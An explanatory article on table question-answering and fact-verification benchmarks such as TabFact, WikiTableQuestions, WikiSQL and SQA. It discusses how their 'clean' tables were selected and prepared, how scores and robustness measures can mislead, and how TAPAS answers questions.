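# Table question-answering benchmarks built on clean tables, and what their scores show

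## What table question-answering benchmarks test, and what a clean table is

Table question answering is the task of answering a natural-language question from one or more tables. For example, a system might be given a table of a shop's orders and asked how many came from Canada. *A Survey on Table Question Answering* (Jin, Siebert and colleagues, 2022) traces the task back to querying databases in natural language. Researchers later extended it to tables from web pages, spreadsheets and financial reports, and most of the systems they now study are large language models. In a related task, table fact verification, the system reads a statement and decides whether the table supports or contradicts it. *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covers both tasks together, since a statement can be rephrased as a question.

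Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which consist of tables, questions about them, an answer key and a scoring rule. TabFact pairs statements with small Wikipedia tables, WikiTableQuestions asks questions about Wikipedia tables, and FinQA calls for calculations on single pages of financial reports. TAPAS, often mentioned alongside them, is a model that researchers test on such datasets. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions that the system gets right.

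### From a question to a score

Jin and colleagues give an example from the airline industry. The table has rows for measures such as revenue passenger miles and available seat miles, and columns for 2017, 2016 and 2015. The question asks for the "mainline RPM" of American Airlines in 2017, and the answer is 201,351. To find it, a reader has to recognize that RPM stands for revenue passenger miles, which the table spells out, and look where that row meets the 2017 column. The row label gives the unit as millions, so the answer is about 201 billion miles.

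Most questions need some version of four steps: find the relevant columns, select the relevant rows, interpret the values in them, and compute the answer. (In the airline table, the rows and columns swap roles.) The same survey translates "What's the lowest pick in round 1?" into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, as `SELECT MIN(Pick) FROM mytable WHERE Rnd = 1`. The query uses two columns, selects the rows for round 1 and takes the minimum. It has no step for interpreting values, so it works only if every first-round row has the number 1 in the `Rnd` column, rather than "first" or "R1".

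Questions depend on these steps to different degrees. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) uses three levels of difficulty: lookups, such as finding the description of air carrier 20398; aggregations, such as finding the total delay of flights from one airport; and complex calculations, such as finding the correlation between departure and arrival delays. Some evidence suggests that combining steps is harder than doing each one alone. In *TabularMath*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2025) turned school mathematics problems into tables. Models did better at reading off a single value needed for a problem than at solving the whole problem, by more than 20% on average.

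The most common grading rule is exact match, which accepts only an answer identical to the key, sometimes with a small numerical tolerance. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds and found exact matching in 81.3% of them. The rule is objective and easy to apply, but it can reject "Jan 1" where the key has "01-01". Many evaluators therefore convert answers to a standard form before comparing them. As Zhou and colleagues point out, they don't all use the same conversion, so scores still depend slightly on formatting and are harder to compare across studies.

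### Four things "clean" can mean

Descriptions of benchmark tables as "clean" run together at least four properties, and a table can have some of them without the others.

One property of a clean table is a regular layout. The standard reference, Hadley Wickham's *Tidy Data* (2014), gives three rules: each variable forms a column, each observation forms a row, and each type of observational unit forms a table. One of his examples is a Pew Research Center table on religion and income in the United States, with a row for each religious group and a column for each income band. It breaks the rules because headings such as "$10-20k" are values of the variable income. Wickham's tidy version gives each count its own row, under the columns religion, income and frequency. A flat table, with one header row and one record per row, meets a weaker standard. The Pew table has a single header row but is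 not tidy. Tables with hierarchical headers, where a cell's meaning depends on labels at more than one level, are further from the ideal. Jin and colleagues found that most datasets made up of tables alone have a regular structure, and they name HiTab and AIT-QA as the exceptions.

A table with a regular layout can still contain faulty values, such as blanks, placeholders like 9999, or a journey that ends before it starts. These faults are called data artifacts. Wickham lists parsing dates, identifying missing values and matching similar but not identical values as cleaning jobs separate from tidying.

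"Clean" may also mean that the scope is limited to one fairly small table that somebody has already found. *Octopus* (2026), a study of how to find tables in large collections, describes the single given table as the traditional set-up, and Abhyankar, Chaurasia and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in *RUST-BENCH* about benchmarks built on small, uniform tables. How much size matters depends on the model. TabularMath sets the same underlying problems with tables of about 41 cells and about 162 cells. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, scored 73.18% with the smaller tables and 47.30% with the larger ones, while the much larger DeepSeek v3 fell only from 88.63% to 85.83%.

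Questions are much harder when the model has to find the table first. *LakeQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models search tools and a collection of about 40 million files from Wikipedia and the US government's open-data site. To answer one question, a model must identify the neighbourhoods that border Clinton Hill in Brooklyn, find their elementary schools, narrow those by class size, and pick the school that had the fewest violent incidents. The question doesn't name the files. GPT-5.2 scored 18.37% by exact match. Models failed mostly because they never found or opened the documents they needed.

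The last property of a clean table is guaranteed answerability, meaning that the table contains what the question needs and only one answer is right. Tian and colleagues made 1,000 of their problems unanswerable by deleting a necessary value from half of them and adding a contradictory value to the other half. The correct response was to decline. They warned the models that the table might have omissions, but most still failed to identify the flaws and gave misleading answers, with error rates above 50% in some cases. Models that received the warning also did worse on sound problems.

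The question can be flawed as well as the table. In *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) give the example "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?", which doesn't specify which years to use or when summer begins. They examined the questions in 15 datasets and found that only a small fraction had a single verifiable reading. The answer keys still allow only one intended answer, so the guarantee that every question can be answered depends partly on the benchmark makers' choice of which answer to accept.

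### Five orders

A small invented table shows what consistent values are worth.

| Order | Country |
|---|---|
| 1 | USA |
| 2 | U.S. |
| 3 | United States |
| 4 | Canada |
| 5 | USA |

The table is tiny and its layout follows all of Wickham's rules, but a program can still miscount the orders from the United States. If it counts only the cells identical to "USA", it returns 2. The right answer is 4, because "U.S." and "United States" name the same country. The mistake is easy to miss because the program raises no error and 2 is a plausible number of orders.

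A country entry is a categorical value, meaning that it names a class. Such values are resolved when each class has one spelling or code. If a benchmark's makers resolve them in advance by writing "USA" in rows 2 and 3, the literal count is also 4. A system must still find the column, select the rows and count, but it no longer has to interpret the entries, so the benchmark can't distinguish a system that can interpret "U.S." from one that only compares strings.

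Whether the odd spellings matter depends on the question. If the question is how many orders the table lists, the answer is 5 whatever the second column contains. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical cells for a question *Q* as those in both *E* and *D(Q)*, written *E* ∩ *D(Q)*, where *E* is the set of cells that contain an error and *D(Q)* is the set of cells whose values can affect the answer. A table with no critical cells is clean for that question, even if other cells contain errors.

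### Selecting, transforming, restricting

Benchmark makers who found the orders table could handle it in three ways, and the score would mean something different in each.

Benchmark builders could use selection, discarding a table that spells a country's name several ways and picking one that already has a single spelling per country. TabFact's small Wikipedia tables and FinQA's single report pages both reflect choices of this kind. The selected tables are real, so the score does describe performance on some real data, but these tables may not resemble the ones left out.

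Benchmark builders could keep a table and correct it. For *RADAR*, a benchmark that inserts errors into clean tables, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had data-science experts find public tables with at least 500 rows and 20 columns. The experts then cleaned and normalised many of them by hand. These source tables had clean values but were not small, which is one reason to distinguish the senses of "clean". After a transformation, the model works on a table that its original owner never had. Selecting, reshaping and correcting tables before the model is given them all count as preprocessing, and in ordinary office work somebody has to do it.

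Benchmark makers can also leave the table alone and restrict the question. "How many rows contain exactly the text USA?" has the answer 2, and answering it requires no knowledge of geography. Wolff and Hulsebos made a milder change when they revised the question templates of an existing benchmark, TQA-Bench. One template had produced "Where is the 16S21E21G001S?", which could reasonably be answered with a county, a latitude or a longitude. They rewrote it to ask for the county. This is surely an improvement, since marking a reasonable answer wrong measures nothing useful, but it also removes a decision that a person with a real question might have left to the system. Makers can restrict the answers too. The original TQA-Bench offered multiple-choice options, and Wolff and Hulsebos object that this puts the correct answer in the prompt.

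The answer key can also be wrong even when the table and question are left unchanged. If the benchmark's makers computed the key with a literal query for "USA", the key would be 2, and a model's correct answer would be marked wrong.

### Two ways to measure a fall

Researchers measure how much table preparation contributes to a model's accuracy by asking the same questions about prepared tables and about altered or unprepared ones. They commonly summarize the result as a drop or a robustness ratio. The drop is accuracy on the original tables minus accuracy on the altered tables, in percentage points. The robustness ratio is accuracy on the altered tables divided by accuracy on the original tables. Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, use the ratio because it allows comparison between models that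 have different accuracy on the original tables.

Measuring robustness by the drop in score, or by the ratio of the altered score to the original, can also make a weak model look good. Suppose model A scores 90% on the original tables and 63% on the altered ones, a drop of 27 points and a ratio of 70%. Model B scores 20% and then 18%, a drop of 2 points and a ratio of 90%. B is more robust by both measures, but A is the better choice for analysing altered tables because it still answers far more questions correctly. The problem is worse in fact verification, where a system that guesses at random between "supported" and "contradicted" can expect to score 50% on any set of tables, and so have a ratio of 100%.

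This happened when Dutta and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on a mixture of intact and distorted tables. Its accuracy rose from 32.61% to 55.87% on the intact tables and from 30.43% to 39.13% on the distorted ones, but its robustness ratio fell from 93% to 70%.

The drop in accuracy misleads in the same direction. Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Same Content, Different Representations*, kept the content of tables fixed while merging several columns into one column of written sentences. The accuracy of a system that translated questions into SQL fell from 69.14% to 38.65%, a loss of more than 30 points. The language model Qwen3-235B, answering directly, lost 1.5 points, from 38.20% to 36.70%, but the SQL system was still slightly more accurate on the rewritten tables. The study reports these differences with a percent sign, a common practice that can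 be misread. Model A's fall from 90% to 63% is 27 percentage points, but 30 percent of its original score. Both measures are hard to interpret without the two accuracies behind them.

### Clean tables as a control

A score on clean tables may measure only reasoning over data that someone else has prepared, rather than reasoning over tables in general. Wickham repeats the common saying that cleaning and preparation take up 80% of data analysis. That figure is folklore more than measurement, but if it is even roughly right, reasoning over prepared data covers much less of an analyst's job than reasoning over tables in general.

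Clean tables can help identify why a model gets an answer wrong. Suppose a model is given the five orders and answers 2. It may not have connected "U.S." with "USA", or it may have made the connection and miscounted. Its answer on the original table does not show which. If it answers 4 once the spellings are resolved, miscounting becomes an unlikely explanation. Bean and colleagues discuss this problem more generally as one of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to represent. They recommend testing subtasks on their own, because subtasks that are not measured separately can confound the result. Gomm and colleagues want to test how a model interprets a question separately from how it carries out the analysis, for much the same reason.

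RADAR uses clean tables as a control. Gu and colleagues cleaned their tables so that the only errors would be the ones they inserted. OpenAI's o4-mini, running as a code agent (a model that can write and run code on the table before it answers), answered every question on the clean versions correctly. An inability to do the calculations is therefore not a plausible explanation for its failures on the tables with inserted errors.

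The clean score is informative here because of the second measurement. Taken alone, it does not meet another of Bean and colleagues' requirements, that test items should represent the whole range of the task. Their example is a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result does not predict performance on larger numbers. Tables with resolved values are similarly convenient. A model that scores 95% on them might answer either 4 or 2 when given the five orders in their original spelling.

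## TabFact: checking statements against small Wikipedia tables

TabFact is a table fact verification benchmark built from English statements about Wikipedia tables. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) created it because most earlier work on checking claims used plain text as evidence. It contains 16,573 tables and 118,275 statements, and researchers were still reporting scores on it in 2026.

Chen and colleagues chose tables that were clean in layout and limited in scope. They also set rules for writing statements that were meant to ensure each one had a definite answer. They do not describe checking whether the values in the cells were correct.

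### Choosing the tables and writing the statements

The tables came from WikiTables, a large collection of tables from Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues removed tables they considered too complicated or too big, such as those with cells spanning several rows or columns or with LaTeX symbols (code for typesetting mathematics). About 18,000 "relatively clean tables" remained, all with fewer than 50 rows and 10 columns. Hierarchical headers usually use spanning cells, so the filter probably removed most of those headers too. The average table in the finished dataset has 14 rows and five or six columns, with about two words per cell.

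Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then wrote true statements about the tables through two channels. The simple channel paid $0.45 for five statements, each about a single row and close to the table's wording. The complex channel paid $0.75 for five statements that combined several rows, for example by counting or finding a maximum, or rephrased the table's wording. For a table of contestants on a television show, the instructions for complex statements included "Jenn Grijalva is Runner-Up of the challenge" as an unacceptable example and "there are three male winners in the challenge" as an acceptable one. The simple channel produced 50,244 of the final statements and the complex channel 68,031.

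To get false statements, workers rewrote true ones. "John E. Moss and Phillip Burton are both re-elected" became false when a worker replaced Burton with George Paul Miller, who had lost his party's nomination. Workers had to keep the style and length of the original, and they could not simply add "not" or "never". These rules were meant to keep systems from learning to spot false statements by their wording, and they seem to have worked. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to classify the statements without the tables, it scored 50.5%, about the same as guessing.

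Chen and colleagues also removed doubtful cases. They checked one random statement from each batch of five and could reject the whole batch if that statement had typos, used vague words such as "might" or "few", or needed knowledge from outside the table. Other workers then reviewed the surviving statements one by one and eliminated roughly 18% of the true statements and 27% of the false ones. Chen and colleagues left out a possible third label, neutral, for statements that the table neither supports nor contradicts, because workers often disagreed about it and confused it with "refuted".

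To measure agreement on what remained after filtering, they had five workers relabel each of 1,000 statements and calculated Fleiss' kappa, κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed rate of agreement between workers and *e* is the rate expected by chance. The result was 0.75, which is usually considered strong. If the two labels are equally common, *e* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.875, so two workers judging the same statement would still disagree about one time in eight.

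### Three Democrats or five

The main example in Chen and colleagues' paper is a table of elections to the US House of Representatives, shown here without the districts and vote shares.

| Incumbent | Party | Result | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| John E. Moss | democratic | re-elected | John E. Moss (d), John Rakus (r) |
| Phillip Burton | democratic | re-elected | Phillip Burton (d), Edlo E. Powell (r) |
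| George Paul Miller | democratic | lost renomination, democratic hold | Pete Stark (d), Lew M. Warden, Jr. (r) |
| Jerome R. Waldie | republican | re-elected | Jerome R. Waldie (d), Floyd E. Sims (r) |
| John J. McFall | republican | re-elected | John J. McFall (d), unopposed |

The party column lists Waldie and McFall as Republicans, but the candidates column correctly marks both as Democrats with a "(d)". All five incumbents were therefore Democrats.

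One of the statements about this table is "There are three different incumbents from democratic", which the answer key marks as true. A system that takes the party column at face value and counts the rows with "democratic" gets three and earns the point. A system that uses the "(d)" marks to count five Democrats would label the statement false and lose the point.

The conflict doesn't affect every statement about parties. Another statement, which is labeled false in the key, describes five candidates, two of them Democrats and three Republicans. The party column has three Democrats and two Republicans, and the candidates column has nine candidates, five of them Democrats, so the statement is false by either column.

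This contradiction between columns is a data artifact of the kind RADAR later inserted on purpose. A filter on layout and size can't catch it. We can't tell from one example how common such conflicts are in TabFact, but it is a little worrying that one appears in the example chosen to introduce the dataset.

The instructions for workers contain a related mistake. In a table of national football associations, the column "afc cup" has the value 2 for India and Jordan, and one of the example statements is "there are two team which have won the afc cup twice". The column almost certainly gives the number of tournament places allotted to each country's clubs, not the number of titles. Workers following this example could have misread a heading and still written a statement that matched the numbers, and a reviewer with only the table might well have accepted it.

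### Table-BERT and the Latent Program Algorithm

Chen and colleagues tested two methods of their own. One, Table-BERT, turns the table into text and treats the task as a comparison of two passages. It keeps only the columns with entries that match words in the statement, because BERT accepts only a limited amount of text. It then writes out each row with a template, producing text like "row one's game is 51; the date is February". BERT takes this text and the statement as input and outputs a probability that the statement is true. If the probability is above 0.5, the method labels the statement "entailed".

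Table-BERT's accuracy depends heavily on the template used to turn the table into text. It scored 65.1% with rows written out as sentences, 57.0% when the template went down the columns instead, and 50.4%, no better than guessing, when it received the cells with only separators between them. The row template depends on each column having one heading that fits into a sentence and each row describing one thing, so a table with hierarchical headers would need some preprocessing.

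The Latent Program Algorithm (LPA) instead tries to translate the statement into a small program. For the statement about three Democratic incumbents, a suitable program would select the rows where the party is "democratic", count them, and check whether the count equals 3. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It links words in the statement to cells by looking for the longest matching strings.
2. It uses trigger words to choose from about 50 functions. The word "more", for example, brings in a greater-than comparison.
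3. It combines these functions in many ways and keeps programs that use all the linked items and return true or false.
4. A second model, trained to recognise programs that fit a statement, ranks the candidates, and the top one supplies the answer.

LPA depends more on how cell values are written than Table-BERT does. Given the five orders in the previous section and the statement "Four orders came from the United States", it would link the country to the one cell that reads "United States", count one matching row, and reject a true statement. Chen and colleagues describe a similar failure with a tennis result. The cell contained the score "7-5, 6-4", the statement said that a player had won two games, and none of LPA's functions could derive that count from the score.

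LPA scored 65.0% on the full test set, almost the same as Table-BERT. Both did much better on simple statements (78.4% for LPA and 79.1% for Table-BERT) than on complex ones (58.5% and 58.2%).

These figures overstate how often LPA translated a statement into a correct program. In a sample of 100, Chen and colleagues found that it linked the right words and cells 58% of the time, and that its search then found a correct program in 51% of those cases. It therefore had a correct program for just under 30% of statements. But because there are only two labels, a wrong program still gives the right answer about half the time. If LPA had always chosen the correct program when it had one and guessed otherwise, it would have scored about 65% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5), which matches its actual score. It sometimes chose a wrong program when it had a correct one, so its wrong programs must have done slightly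 better than chance.

### From 68% to above the human score

To compare models with people, Chen and colleagues set aside a small test set of about 2,000 statements and gave each statement to five workers. The majority verdict matched the answer key 92.1% of the time. Several later studies used the same test set, so their results are directly comparable.

Models trained specifically on tables closed most of the gap within three years. TAPAS reached 83.9%. Gu, Fan and colleagues (*PASTA*, 2022) generated 1.2 million practice sentences from Wikipedia tables, hid phrases such as "more than" or "the sum of", and trained a model to fill them in. After further training on TabFact, the model scored 90.6%. It still did worse on larger tables, even within the narrow range of sizes that the filter had left. The tables it made errors on averaged 97.5 cells, compared with 89.0 for the whole test set.

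General chatbots scored lower at first. In *Are Large Language Models Table-based Fact-Checkers?*, Zhang, Si and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, without training it on the task.

| System | Accuracy on the small test set |
|---|---|
| Table-BERT | 68.1% |
| LPA | 68.9% |
| GPT-3.5, with two worked examples | 75.7% |
| Llama 2 (7B), trained on TabFact | 82.3% |
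| TAPAS | 83.9% |
| PASTA | 90.6% |
| Majority of five workers | 92.1% |

GPT-3.5's score also depended on the prompt. Without worked examples, it ranged from 57.8% to 74.9% across five prompts that asked for the same judgement.

More recent models have passed the human score. *CRAFT* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.7% for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, when given only the table and the statement. The paper's own method has a model reason through both the statement and a reversed version of it, then compare the evidence. One variant raised GPT-5-mini's score to 96.7%. The method helped weaker models more, raising Llama 3.3 70B from 83.4% to 94.1%. Models also no longer need training on TabFact to score well. In *ProgramTab* (2026), the older GPT-4o-mini performed about as well as PASTA without that training.

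Small differences between these scores may not mean much. *From Table to Cell* (2026) reports margins of error, which are rare in this literature. Its language model scored 87.05% ± 2.37 points without planning its reasoning first, and 92.39% ± 1.87 points with planning. Margins like these are nearly as wide as the gap between GPT-5-mini and the human workers.

Scores depend much more on whether a model can reason in writing before it answers. In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026), the open model Qwen3-32B scored 64.1% on TabFact's complex statements when it had to answer immediately, accepting more than half of the false ones. It scored 84.5% when it could reason step by step. With the same change, GPT-4o improved from 73.2% to 87.8% on a random sample of 400 statements, and it reached 91.2% with Python and a better prompt.

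A model could exceed the human score. The workers' majority differed from the answer key on 7.9% of statements, which must include some mistakes by the workers and some in the key, and the score doesn't separate them. An audit of model errors could help. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* audits 20 errors by a code agent on SciTab, a set of claims from computer-science papers, and traces 14 of them to problems in the dataset, such as underspecified claims and wrong labels. SciTab's claims are more ambiguous than TabFact's, so the same proportion can't be assumed for TabFact.

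Models may also have been trained on the test data. TabFact has been public since 2019, and its tables come from Wikipedia, which is in most language models' training data. PASTA was trained on tables from WikiTables, the same collection TabFact used, so its training data may include some of the test tables, though not the statements. One way to check for memorised answers is to hide the evidence and see whether the model still does well. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) did this for its own benchmark of claims about large databases. Without the data, GPT-5-mini scored 36.7%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among three labels. BERT's score of 50.5% on TabFact without the tables shows that the wording of the statements didn't give the answers away, but it doesn't show what models trained years later have memorised.

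Memorisation aside, a score of 95% is good evidence that a model can match a sentence to a small flat table, select rows, compare and count values, and detect when one detail of a sentence is wrong. Neither of the original 2019 methods had much of this ability. The score gives little evidence about finding the right table, reading hierarchical headers or working with thousands of rows. TabFact also doesn't test whether a model can detect that a table can't settle a question, or whether it would treat a faulty column as unreliable, which would have lost it a point in the election example.

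### When the table doesn't settle the matter

TabFact's rules exclude statements that a table neither supports nor contradicts. For example, "John J. McFall spent more on his campaign than Phillip Burton" would not be allowed, because the election table has no column for spending. This rule makes the answer key more reliable, but people who check claims for a living can't discard the ones that their data doesn't cover.

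SEM-TAB-FACTS, a dataset made for a research competition, labels such cases "unknown". In *SemEval-2021 Task 9*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) took the tables from scientific articles, whose tables often have hierarchical headers and specialised vocabulary. They too filtered out some complicated tables, such as those combining several tables in one, so the dataset doesn't cover the full range of tables in journals. The test set has 52 tables and 653 statements: 274 supported, 248 refuted and 131 unknown.

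Wang and colleagues first tested Table-BERT as trained on TabFact. Without the unknown statements, its F1 score, which here works much like accuracy, was 56.77%, against 52.42% for always answering "supported". With them, it was 45.58%, against 42.16%. Most of what the model had learned from TabFact was evidently of little use here. The new subject matter, the headers and the style of the statements could all have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

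They then retrained Table-BERT with unknown statements made by pairing tables with random statements about other tables. Its score on all three labels rose to 48.33%, but its score without the unknown statements fell to 52.96%, barely above the score for always answering "supported". Random statements are also rather easy to recognise as unrelated. The competition's entrants had most trouble with unknown statements that shared words with the table. On average, their systems recognised only 43 of the 131 unknown statements and labelled 72 as supported.

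The best official entry combined 60 models and scored 84.48% on all three labels, or 88.74% without the unknown statements. Some later work goes back to two labels. Gu and colleagues report 84.10% for PASTA on SEM-TAB-FACTS, using a test set of 522 statements, which is exactly the number that are either supported or refuted. Preprocessing can also remove the difficulty of multiple header rows. One team in the competition, Volta, merged them into a single row before its model read the tables.

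Removing the neutral class can also penalise a model for caution. In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, Qwen3-32B could answer "not enough info" on TabFact even though that answer is never correct there. When it reasoned step by step, it gave that answer for 426 of 8,609 statements, which accounted for almost a third of its errors. Excluding those statements would raise its accuracy from 84.5% to 88.9%. Most of these answers were probably mistakes, because the workers had carefully removed unclear statements, but some may have been reasonable objections to a statement or a table, which the scoring also counts as errors. Zhang and colleagues instead counted any reply without a recognisable verdict as "refuted", so a model that declined to judge would be marked correct whenever the statement was false.

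Theologitis and colleagues restored the third label on a much larger scale. Their databases average 11 tables and 4.6 million records, far too much for a model to read, so the models had to query them in SQL. One claim, about a database of California schools, is that most families in the town of Hyampom prefer homeschooling. The database has no information on homeschooling, so the correct answer is "not enough info", as it is for a third of the claims in the test set.

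GPT-5-mini did best of the 30 models, with 82.7%, and 17 models scored below 55%. It recognised 77.7% of the unanswerable claims, and when it answered "not enough info" it was right 96.3% of the time. The small open model Qwen3 8B recognised 94.0% of the unanswerable claims, but it gave the same answer to so many other claims that the answer was right only 45.0% of the time. GPT-5-mini gave this answer too rarely, which would not lower its score on TabFact. This explains only part of its lower score on the databases, because it also misjudged about a quarter of the true claims.

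## WikiTableQuestions, WikiSQL and SQA: the datasets used to test TAPAS

Google researchers released a model called TAPAS (short for "table parser") in 2020 and tested it on WikiTableQuestions, WikiSQL and SQA, three sets of questions about Wikipedia tables (Herzig, Nowak and colleagues, 2020). Guessing helps much less on these datasets than on TabFact, because the answer can be almost any name, date or number.

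| Dataset | Tables | Questions | Where the questions came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | 2,108 | 22,033 | Crowd workers wrote them |
| WikiSQL | 24,241 | 80,654 | A program generated database queries, and workers put them into English |
| SQA | 982 | 17,553 | Workers split questions from WikiTableQuestions into simpler steps |

The tables in all three datasets have a clean layout, with column names in a header row, but the cell values are close to what Wikipedia's editors typed.

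### How WikiTableQuestions was made

*Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015) introduced WikiTableQuestions, which uses randomly chosen Wikipedia data tables with at least 8 rows and 5 columns. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote trivia questions about each table. To get harder questions, Pasupat and Liang gave them one of 36 prompts for each question, such as "The question should require calculation". Other workers then answered the questions from the table, and Pasupat and Liang kept the roughly 69% of questions for which at least two workers agreed on the answer.

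One table in WikiTableQuestions lists the Summer Olympics by year, city, country and number of nations. One question about it is how many more participants there were in 1900 than in the first year, and the answer is 24 − 14 = 10. In a sample of 200 questions, Pasupat and Liang found that only 13.5% were plain lookups, while another 24.5% needed a superlative such as the largest or the last. They also kept the test tables out of the training set, so a system may have to handle column names it has never seen.

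In preprocessing, they removed images and other non-text content, and split any cell that spanned several rows or columns, copying its content into each part. This makes lookups easier but can change a total. For example, if a single cell reading "120 km" covers two days of a rally, each day has its own 120 km after the split, and a program that adds up the column counts the distance twice.

Pasupat and Liang did not standardise the values. They describe the tables as "semi-structured and not normalized", and cite cells that hold more than one piece of information, such as "Beijing, China" and "200 km". If the five orders from the first section had been in a Wikipedia table, the dataset would have kept both "U.S." and "United States".

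Their own system interpreted such cells by turning each table into a graph in which a cell could have several readings, so that "1900" could be a number, a date or a name, depending on the question. It answered 37.1% of the test questions correctly, against 24.3% for a simpler version that could only look up and count. Although the tables were regular grids, 29% of its errors on the development data (questions set aside for tuning) came from values it could not normalise or assign a type. These included times such as "3.45.79" and cells that combined a city with its country.

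### WikiSQL and SQA

Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Seq2SQL*, needed a large number of questions paired with SQL queries, so they generated the queries first. They started from an existing collection of Wikipedia tables and discarded any table with

- rows of different lengths,
- an empty header cell,
- a cell of more than 50 characters,
- fewer than 5 rows or 5 columns, or
- a row in which over 40% of the cells were identical.

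Zhong and colleagues also deleted the last row of every remaining table, because web tables often end with a row of totals, which a query would treat as another record. In a table without totals, this removes a real record. They computed the answers from the shortened tables, so the two are consistent, but an answer may no longer match the Wikipedia page.

A program then wrote six random queries for each table and used a template to turn each one into a crude question. A worker who could see the table's first four rows rephrased the question in natural English. Two other workers checked that the meaning was the same, and the question stayed in the dataset if at least one approved it.

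Random queries can produce odd questions. The main example in the paper is a table of players drafted by Canadian football teams, with the question "How many CFL teams are from York College?" The query counts the entries in the team column where the college is "York", and returns 2. Teams don't come from colleges, so someone interested in the draft would probably have asked how many players came from York, which has the same answer.

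The method has a more serious weakness when spellings vary, because WikiSQL's answers come from literal queries. For the five orders, its answer key would have given the wrong count of 2. The workers compared one wording of the question with another and did not check the answer against the table.

SQA is a conversational dataset built on WikiTableQuestions. Workers broke complex questions into sequences of about three simpler ones, each answered by one or more table cells. SQA therefore never requires a system to count or add. The difficulty is that a later question may refer to an earlier answer.

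### How TAPAS answers a question

Most earlier systems translated a question into a query or small program and ran it on the table. TAPAS instead selects cells and, if necessary, applies one operation to them. Herzig and colleagues illustrate this with a table of wrestling champions, shown here with the first two columns swapped.

| Wrestler | Rank | Reigns | Total days as champion |
|---|---|---|---|
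| Lou Thesz | 1 | 3 | 3,749 |
| Ric Flair | 2 | 8 | 3,103 |
| Harley Race | 3 | 7 | 1,799 |
| Dory Funk Jr. | 4 | 1 | 1,563 |
| Dan Severn | 5 | 2 | 1,559 |
| Gene Kiniski | 6 | 1 | 1,131 |

One question asks for the average time as champion for the top two wrestlers. TAPAS should select 3,749 and 3,103 and apply AVERAGE, which gives 3,426.

TAPAS extends BERT, which takes a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input. The question comes first in the sequence, followed by the contents of the table. The sequence alone doesn't preserve the table's rows and columns, so TAPAS adds embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers, to each token. Column and row embeddings record the token's place in the table, which for "3,103" is the fourth column and the second row. Rank embeddings record the order of the values in a column, with 1 for the smallest, so in the last column Kiniski's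 1,131 has rank 1 and Thesz's 3,749 has rank 6. TAPAS includes them because the word pieces that make up a number carry little information about its size. For SQA, another embedding marks the cells that answered the previous question. If the model has just listed the three lowest-ranked wrestlers and the next question is "Out of these, who had more than one reign?", the marks identify the three rows to consider.

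TAPAS relies heavily on its row and column embeddings. When Herzig and colleagues removed them from a version of the model with shorter training, its accuracy on WikiTableQuestions fell from 29.0% to 17.3%. Removing only the rank embeddings raised accuracy from 29.0% to 30.7%, but lowered the scores on WikiSQL and SQA.

TAPAS produces two results from this input. First, it chooses a column and gives each cell in that column a probability of being selected, setting the probability of all other cells to 0. Second, it gives a probability to each of four operations: NONE, COUNT, SUM and AVERAGE. To answer a question, it applies the most likely operation to the cells with a probability above 0.5. NONE returns the cells themselves, which is enough for a question such as "Who had the most reigns?"

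Training is harder, because WikiTableQuestions supplies only the final answer. Nothing in the data links 3,426 to two particular cells or to an average. A program could search for combinations that produce the right number, but many of them would be accidents. If the answer is 5, for instance, counting any five cells produces it. Herzig and colleagues avoid the search by computing a "soft" version of each operation from the probabilities:

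- COUNT = Σ p(c)
- SUM = Σ p(c)·T[c]
- AVERAGE = SUM / COUNT

Here p(c) is the probability of selecting cell c, T[c] is the number in that cell, and the sums run over all cells in the table.

Suppose that partway through training the model gives Thesz's days a probability of 0.9, Flair's 0.8, Race's 0.1 and the others 0. The soft count is 1.8. The soft sum is 0.9 × 3,749 + 0.8 × 3,103 + 0.1 × 1,799, or about 6,036, and the soft average is about 3,354. If the model also gives AVERAGE a probability of 0.7, SUM 0.2 and COUNT 0.1, its prediction is the sum of the three results weighted by these probabilities, about 3,555. The correct answer is 3,426, so the prediction is 129 too high. The prediction changes smoothly with all the probabilities, so ordinary neural-network training can adjust them to reduce the error.

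When a numeric answer also appears in the table, it could come from selecting a cell or from a calculation. For example, the number of wrestlers with only one reign is 2, but 2 also appears in the table as Severn's number of reigns and Flair's rank. In such cases, TAPAS uses its current probability for NONE to decide which of the two to train on.

### Replacing one number with text

T[c] has to be a number. If an editor had written "eight and a half years" in Flair's row instead of 3,103, the layout would be just as regular, and a person could convert the years to about 3,105 days and get an average within a day or so of the original.

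TAPAS assigns ranks if a column's values "can be parsed as floats or dates", and this entry is neither. Under a strict reading of that rule, the whole column loses its ranks; under a looser one, only Flair's cell is affected, and it gets the code for "not comparable". Either way, T[c] has no value for that cell, and the paper doesn't specify how the software should handle the gap. If the software leaves the cell out, the average is 3,749. If it counts the cell as zero, the average is 1,874.5. Both averages are wrong even if the model selects exactly the right cells, and none of its operations can convert years into days. Answers to questions about the number of reigns wouldn't change, since they don't depend on this column.

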